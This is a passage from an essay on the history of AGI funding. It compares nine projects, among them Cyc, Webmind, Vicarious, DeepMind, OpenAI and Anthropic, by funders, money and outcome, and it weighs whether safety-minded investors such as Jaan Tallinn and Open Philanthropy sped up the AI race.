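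These figures favour Legg, and *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* also supports him, arguing that teams willing to use imperfect methods would have the advantage in building AGI. But the figures also depend on the assumption that his organisation could make a promising design safer late in its development. If Yudkowsky was right that safety has to shape the whole design, Legg's teams might be no safer than anyone else's, and the gain of 2 points would disappear. The extra teams could also make everyone hurry. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 of an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win. *Heading off a nearterm AGI arms race* treats a wave of newly funded AGI teams, following a $15 million investment in the company Vicarious, as one of the worst cases. It proposes that programmers refuse to work on unsafe AGI, which might be effective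 while they are scarce enough to find other jobs easily.

Backing only one careful project does not necessarily avoid this danger. Forum users still argue about how much the Singularity Institute sped up the race to AGI. One participant in *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* doubts that the institute's ambition to build a friendly AI made much difference, but treats Yudkowsky's talks and introductions as a separate question. The talks and introductions cost the institute very little, and one of them led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind.

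## How the bets turned out

Realistic odds for such calculations have to come from the projects that funders actually backed. The table compares nine of them. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic used deep learning and did extremely well. The other six took different approaches, and four of them still exist in some form, but none has come close to AGI.

| Project | Approach | Main funders | Money | Years | Result for the funders | Result for the science |
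|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Hand-coded knowledge | A consortium of American technology companies, then government agencies and business clients | About $200 million | 1984 to now | Working databases for some clients | A huge store of common-sense rules that few outsiders use |
| Webmind | Cognitive architecture | A founder's family, rich individuals, a small venture firm | Total not published | 1997–2001 | Bankruptcy | An unfinished system, and people who went on to other AGI projects |
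| Numenta | Brain modelling | Jeff Hawkins and other private investors | Not published | 2005 to now | No sale or stock-market listing | A theory of the cortex, and ways to run neural networks faster |
| OpenCog | Cognitive architecture | The Singularity Institute, a Hong Kong government fund, later SingularityNET | Total not published | 2008 to now | Promised stages missed | Open code that a small community uses |
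| Vicarious | Brain modelling | Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, venture firms | About $250 million | 2010–2022 | Sale to Alphabet at an undisclosed price | Vision software that learned from few examples |
| SingularityNET | An online market for AI programs, linked to OpenCog | Buyers of its cryptocurrency | $36 million in its first sale | 2017 to now | Gains or losses depending on when buyers sold | A rewrite of OpenCog |
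| DeepMind | Deep learning and reinforcement learning | Founders Fund and other investors | £41 million before its sale | 2010–2014 as an independent company | Over 40 times their money for first-round investors | Programs that mastered games and predicted the shapes of proteins |
| OpenAI | Deep learning | Donors, then Microsoft and other investors | $133 million in gifts, then vastly more in investment | 2015 to now | No return for donors; shares worth about $130 billion for the charity in 2025 | Proof that enlarging language models makes them far more capable |
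| Anthropic | Deep learning | Jaan Tallinn, FTX, Amazon, Google and others | $141 billion by June 2026 | 2021 to now | Enormous gains for early investors who kept their shares | Leading language models, and research on how they work inside |

### Cyc

Doug Lenat's first funders were American technology companies that feared losing the computer industry to Japan, whose government had started a large AI programme called the Fifth Generation in the early 1980s. The companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Lenat, then a professor at Stanford, thought he and half a dozen students would need more than a lifetime to give a computer common sense, so he accepted MCC's offer in 1984. In MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), he recalled that for the first ten years his team only had to report to MCC once or twice a year.

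Lenat had already written two programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, but both soon stopped finding anything new. He concluded that a program needs a lot of everyday knowledge before it can learn on its own. Under a plan he called "priming the knowledge pump", his staff would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to start reading ordinary text. What it learned from each text would help it understand the next.

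According to Liu's *Cyc*, a history based on old papers, talks and deleted web pages, the first schedule for Lenat's team, from 1985, was to encode 400 encyclopedia articles of different kinds by 1988 and 30,000 similar ones by 1993. Most articles had one paragraph, and a paragraph took one person about a day, so Lenat budgeted 150 person-years. The arithmetic was reasonable, but the team soon decided that it was encoding the wrong thing, because an encyclopedia leaves out whatever its readers already know. One of Lenat's test cases was a pair of sentences saying that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened. To understand them, a program has to know what death is, that the two men had fought each other, and why a general might mourn an enemy.

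Lenat repeatedly pushed back the date by which Cyc would have enough hand-entered knowledge to learn on its own. In 1990 he still expected this by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within another ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would hold 100 million statements by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows, and would have learned everything humanity knows by 2011. In 2022 it held about 30 million. Liu puts the total cost at $200 million and 2,000 person-years. The early figures are less certain because Cycorp, which now owns Cyc, says the first decade alone cost $100 million, while Liu found a total of only $60 million by 2002.

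Drawing conclusions from so many statements was also hard. A general-purpose reasoning program took too long to answer most questions, so the team wrote more than a thousand others, each for a narrow kind of problem. By 2007 the engineers had noticed that the system ran faster without the general program, which they turned off in 2010.

Lenat made Cyc a separate company, Cycorp, at the end of 1994. The staff owned all the shares, so no investor could force a sale or replace him. About half of the revenue came from American government agencies and the rest from companies, mostly for software that could search several databases with one question. This income kept Cycorp profitable and free of debt, but Lenat told MIT Technology Review that "we have had to tack with the funding winds". He thought perhaps half of the money moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

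In 2016 Lenat judged Cyc finished enough to sell widely through a new company, Lucid, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). It did not sell widely, though Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* reports that its clients have included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat died in 2023, after arguing in one of his last papers that a system like Cyc could make language models more trustworthy. Cycorp now has a chief executive from the healthcare business and sells software for running hospitals and supply chains.

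Liu calls Cyc a failure and found no sign that its common sense gave it an advantage over ordinary database software. The best evidence against that view comes from the Cleveland Clinic project. Lenat, whose company sold Cyc, said that 95% of the statements it used to answer the doctors' questions were already in its store, which suggests that general knowledge does carry over to new subjects. Marcus, who favours combining logic with neural networks, regrets in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that so many people dismiss Cyc, but in 2015 he and a colleague had complained that Cycorp published too little for outsiders to judge it. Cyc's funders paid for the longest trial any approach to AGI has had, but other funders can learn very little from it because Cycorp was so secretive.

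### Webmind

In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Ben Goertzel (2001) wrote of Cyc, "I'm not sure exactly how they've remained funded all these years." His own company, Webmind, had closed a week earlier. He had started it in 1997 to build and sell a thinking machine.

Webmind's first money came in early 1998 from the family of a co-founder, Lisa Pazer, and was enough for a few months. Wealthy readers then sent cheques after a Wall Street Journal column about the company. A friend's loan kept Webmind going until a small Chicago venture firm invested, and more than once the money reached the bank only hours before payday. Andy Siciliano, a retired derivatives trader, became chief executive in 1999 and invested along with his friends.

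By Goertzel's account, a few investors had their own theories of the mind and some sympathy for his, but most just saw clever people doing something exciting during the internet boom. One partner at the Chicago firm raised money by calling Webmind "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see". Investors would get rich if it worked, and otherwise could say they had been part of an interesting swindle.

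Goertzel pictured the mind as many small programs, or agents, that detect patterns in each other's activity and create new agents. Different groups of agents handled reasoning, language, learning and goals. His company, Webmind, grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil, where a team rewrote the core of the system in 1999. All the parts, about 750,000 lines of code, first ran together at the start of 2001. The system was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it. It also had hundreds of settings that affected each other, and it ran too slowly for the team to do enough experiments to find good values. Webmind had planned to finish the machine in the middle of 2002.

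Meanwhile the company tried to earn money from by-products. One program used the news to predict financial markets, and the trade journalist Rogers reported the company's claim that it had raised the share of winning trades from 57% to about 84%. Very few people bought the program. Goertzel learned that traders hear such claims constantly and can't easily tell a good one from a fraud. Donors have a similar problem with AGI. A program that sorted documents by subject found a few customers in 2000, but many of them soon ran out of money too.

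An overseas media company agreed in the summer of 2000 to invest in Webmind, but withdrew after eight months of negotiation. A replacement round then failed when the press reported a minor scandal about one of the investors. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. According to Goertzel, who was looking for money to start a successor, several dozen people kept working without pay.

He blamed weak marketing, bad luck and his own inexperience, and wished he had asked for five years of funding at the height of the boom. But in early 1999, when his investors wanted to put in more money to be safe, he and his colleagues persuaded them to invest less because they expected revenue soon. More money would have let Webmind survive the crash of 2001, but whether it would have produced a thinking machine is much less clear.

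### OpenCog and SingularityNET

OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute helped to start in 2008, reused some of Webmind's ideas in open-source code. A Hong Kong government fund later paid for part of the work through a local university, where the practical goal was to develop video-game characters. Such grants suited a public funder because the work might still help the games industry if the larger design failed. The grants were far smaller than the $25 million over five years that Goertzel had estimated he needed for an "AGI toddler".

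In December 2017, SingularityNET, a new organisation led by Ben Goertzel, sold $36 million of its own cryptocurrency in about a minute. It planned an online market where AI programs would use the currency to buy services from each other. People could buy the currency without believing in OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project, if they expected others to want it later. Its price rose many times over in January 2018, but by the end of that year it had fallen more than 90% from its peak.

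SingularityNET has since paid for a complete rewrite of OpenCog, called Hyperon, and in 2024 it combined its currency with those of two other projects. It still has not produced a toddler-level AI. In 2010 Goertzel estimated that this would take three to eight years with full funding, and more than eight years have passed since the currency sale. This isn't a clean test of his estimate, because much of the money went to the marketplace and other ventures, but it does weaken the explanation that OpenCog lacked only money. It also shows a risk of raising funds from people who are betting on something else, since the buyers had little reason to ask about progress toward that goal.

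### Numenta and Vicarious

Jeff Hawkins funded Numenta because he believed that the whole cortex learns in one basic way, and that a program could copy it. Numenta's first product to reach customers, Grok, monitored data from computer servers and warned of anything unusual. In 2015 the company handed Grok to another firm and published a test for such warning systems. Numenta's own method did best on the test, but this was weak evidence of its superiority because Numenta had also designed the test.

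Numenta later used part of its theory, for a time, to make the rival approach, deep learning, cheaper to run. Only a few per cent of the brain's neurons are active at any moment, and the company's engineers showed that deep-learning networks with most of their connections removed could run much faster on some chips. Work on the original aim continues in the separate Thousand Brains Project, mainly because Hawkins still believes in it and can afford to fund it.

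Dileep George left Numenta in 2010 to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix, a software entrepreneur. They planned to recreate the neocortex, the part of the brain behind movement, vision and language, on a computer. According to Live Science's *Facebook, SpaceX CEOs Invest in Artificial Intelligence Company*, Phoenix said the result would think like a person "except it doesn't have to eat or sleep", but that it might take decades. Zuckerberg, Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher joined a $40 million round anyway. The founders told Fortune (2015) that robots with their software might one day clean up the Fukushima reactor or treat Ebola patients. Vicarious (2020) announced another $50 million from a round led by Khosla Ventures.

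Vicarious announced in 2013 that its software could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out, and published the method in Science in 2017. The software solved about two thirds of the puzzles from one widely used service after learning from very few examples. But Google researchers had already passed 99% on that service's hardest puzzles with a deep-learning network that needed millions of examples, which Google had. A method that learns from little data is more interesting scientifically, but it has less commercial value when a competitor can collect more data.

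The company turned to software for factory and warehouse robots. Intrinsic, a robotics company then owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it in April 2022. Phoenix and a group of engineers joined Intrinsic, and George took a smaller team to DeepMind, according to IoT World Today's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robotic Software Company*. Intrinsic has since become part of Google.

The American Bazaar reports that Vicarious had raised about $250 million and that Intrinsic, the Alphabet company that bought it, did not disclose the price. DeepMind's sale brought roughly ten times what its investors had put in. Alphabet would have had to pay about $2.4 billion for Vicarious to match that return, and a purchase of that size would probably have appeared in its accounts. Vicarious's investors still got something back, unlike Webmind's, because a large company wanted the staff. The founders'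 reputations and the general demand for AI researchers protected the investors, and would have done so almost as well if Vicarious had used a different theory of the brain.

### How few projects these are

The famous cases are a small part of the field. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects in 2020, including only seven of the nine in the table. A similar count for 2017 had found 45, but most of the apparent growth came from better searching. With the new methods, they identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017, so the first count had missed about 25.

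Of those 70 projects, 57 were still active three years later. That is a loss of about 6.6% a year, and at that rate half would be gone after ten years. This is a low rate for organisations that mostly have nothing to sell. But many of them are one professor with a few students, who can stay "active" for decades at almost no cost, so survival is a poor measure of progress in this field.

The true failure rate is probably higher. Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on published information, and a project that ran out of money in its first year may never have published anything. They were also searching in 2020 for projects from 2017, and some defunct projects had already taken down their websites. Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. A new count would have to include many laboratories that investors have funded since ChatGPT, so any change from 72 would reflect investment in deep learning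 more than the range of approaches.

### Learning from so few cases

MCC had no working alternative to Cyc in 1984. A funder who backed neural networks then would have waited a very long time for them to succeed. The network from Geoffrey Hinton's group that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The fastest supercomputers of 1984 performed about a billion a second, so they would have needed about 16 years. No one in 1984 could have supplied the million or so labelled photographs the network learned from, either.

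The people behind other failed projects could claim that they also lacked only computing power, and in Webmind's case this can be roughly checked. Goertzel's system was hundreds of times too slow in 2001, and computers improved by that much within about fifteen years. OpenCog had the faster machines and everything its designers had learned, but it still fell far behind schedule. Cheap computing brought dramatic improvement to deep learning but not to the designed architectures. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenCog had far fewer people than the leading deep-learning groups.

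The six disappointing projects also represent only three separate lines of work, because OpenCog grew out of Webmind, SingularityNET out of OpenCog, and Vicarious out of Numenta. If each line had a 20% chance of reaching AGI by now, there would still be a 51% chance that all three failed. If each had a 5% chance, that figure would be 86%. The failures are therefore only 1.7 times as likely under the 5% estimate as under the 20% estimate. A donor who thought the two estimates equally likely beforehand should now give the 5% estimate a probability of about 63%.

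The successes are also related, since OpenAI began as a response to DeepMind and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They are closer to one discovery about deep learning that three companies exploited than to three separate good bets. Not every company that used it succeeded. Inflection AI, which DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started in 2022, raised about $1.5 billion to train language models, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired him and most of the staff, leaving the funders with a shell of the original company.

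The largest gap in the evidence concerns the projects that funders turned down. Agencies usually keep rejected proposals confidential, and an investor who declines in conversation leaves no record. Judging whether funders choose well requires comparing the projects they accepted with those they refused, but most of the refused projects never got far enough to compare. So even when a funded project did badly, the history of AGI funding can't show that the funder had a better option.

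### The dispute over safety-minded funders

Some funders of the successful labs feared what those labs might build. Jaan Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic, Open Philanthropy backed OpenAI, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX backed Anthropic and also funded AI safety research. People who share their fears have argued ever since about whether the funding made the danger worse.

The critics see a chain of cause and effect. The Singularity Institute's conference led DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. Google's purchase of DeepMind then provoked Musk into helping to start OpenAI. That same year, he attended an AI safety conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded. OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic. At each step, people worried about AI supplied money, introductions or recruits, and another laboratory joined the race.

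The funders mostly said they wanted influence. Musk said in a 2014 television interview that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence", not for profit. When Open Philanthropy announced its OpenAI grant in 2017, it said it expected the research it was funding to bring less benefit than the partnership, which would give it a part in OpenAI's decisions on safety and governance.

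Tallinn had hoped that an investor who cared about safety could stay close to the builders and argue for caution. In a 2023 interview, he doubted that this strategy had worked. He welcomed the existence of a laboratory focused on safety but also described it as proliferation. That March, he had signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The laboratories did not pause, including the one whose first funding round he had led.

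Whether the money made a difference varies by company. Tallinn's 1% holding in DeepMind would have cost about £580,000 at the second round's price, out of the £41 million that DeepMind raised. The company would almost certainly have gone ahead without him. Thiel's investment in the first round was much harder to replace, but he was not acting out of fear of AI.

Open Philanthropy's grant mattered more, because OpenAI's finances were fragile at the time. But another donor might have replaced it, as Reid Hoffman did when Musk withheld his donations, and Microsoft invested two years after the grant. Without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI might have grown more slowly for a year or two, or become a business sooner.

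The critics have a better case with Anthropic. FTX and the investors in the round that Tallinn led supplied nearly all of its first $704 million, before other investors had learned from ChatGPT how much such a company could be worth. If FTX and Tallinn's group had all refused, Anthropic might have started much smaller. But its founders would have kept working on AI, and most could have stayed at OpenAI or joined Google and built similar systems there. These early investors are therefore responsible for only the part of Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI that would not have happened without their money, and nobody has measured that part.

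Safety-minded funders can't easily defend their investments by claiming both that the money made no difference to the race and that it bought real influence. If other investors would gladly have bought the same shares, the funder did little to speed up AI but also had little to bargain with. A funder whose money nobody else would have replaced could have insisted on strict conditions, but is also responsible for much of what followed.

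Tallinn lost his seat on DeepMind's board when Google bought the company. As part of the sale, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but DeepMind's later attempt to win legal independence from Google failed in 2021.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included former Open Philanthropy employee Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman was back as chief executive and Toner had agreed to leave the board. The board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it did not control the employees or the computers that the company needed to function.

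The evidence from Anthropic is more favourable. The company had a working chatbot in 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released its own chatbot four months later. This restraint lasted less than a year and did not prevent the race. Anthropic has also spent heavily on studying how neural networks work internally. Some of that research would have happened anyway, since several of the researchers had done similar work at OpenAI.

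If later funding rounds had diluted FTX's $500 million stake in Anthropic from 7.8% to 2.6%, it would have been worth about $25 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation, or 50 times what FTX paid. A safety-minded investor who had put in $10 million on the same terms and kept the stake would have about $500 million that could go to safety research. That is more than any donor could have raised for the field in 2022, and roughly thirty times what Open Philanthropy has given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

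But the wealth arrives late. If an investment brought dangerous AI closer by a month, its profits have to fund more safety progress than all the world's researchers would have made in that month. This is possible if the field lacks money. If it lacks experienced people or time, the profits can't make up for the lost month. A large shareholder also has less reason to support a pause that would lower the value of the shares, even if the shareholder plans to give all the money away.
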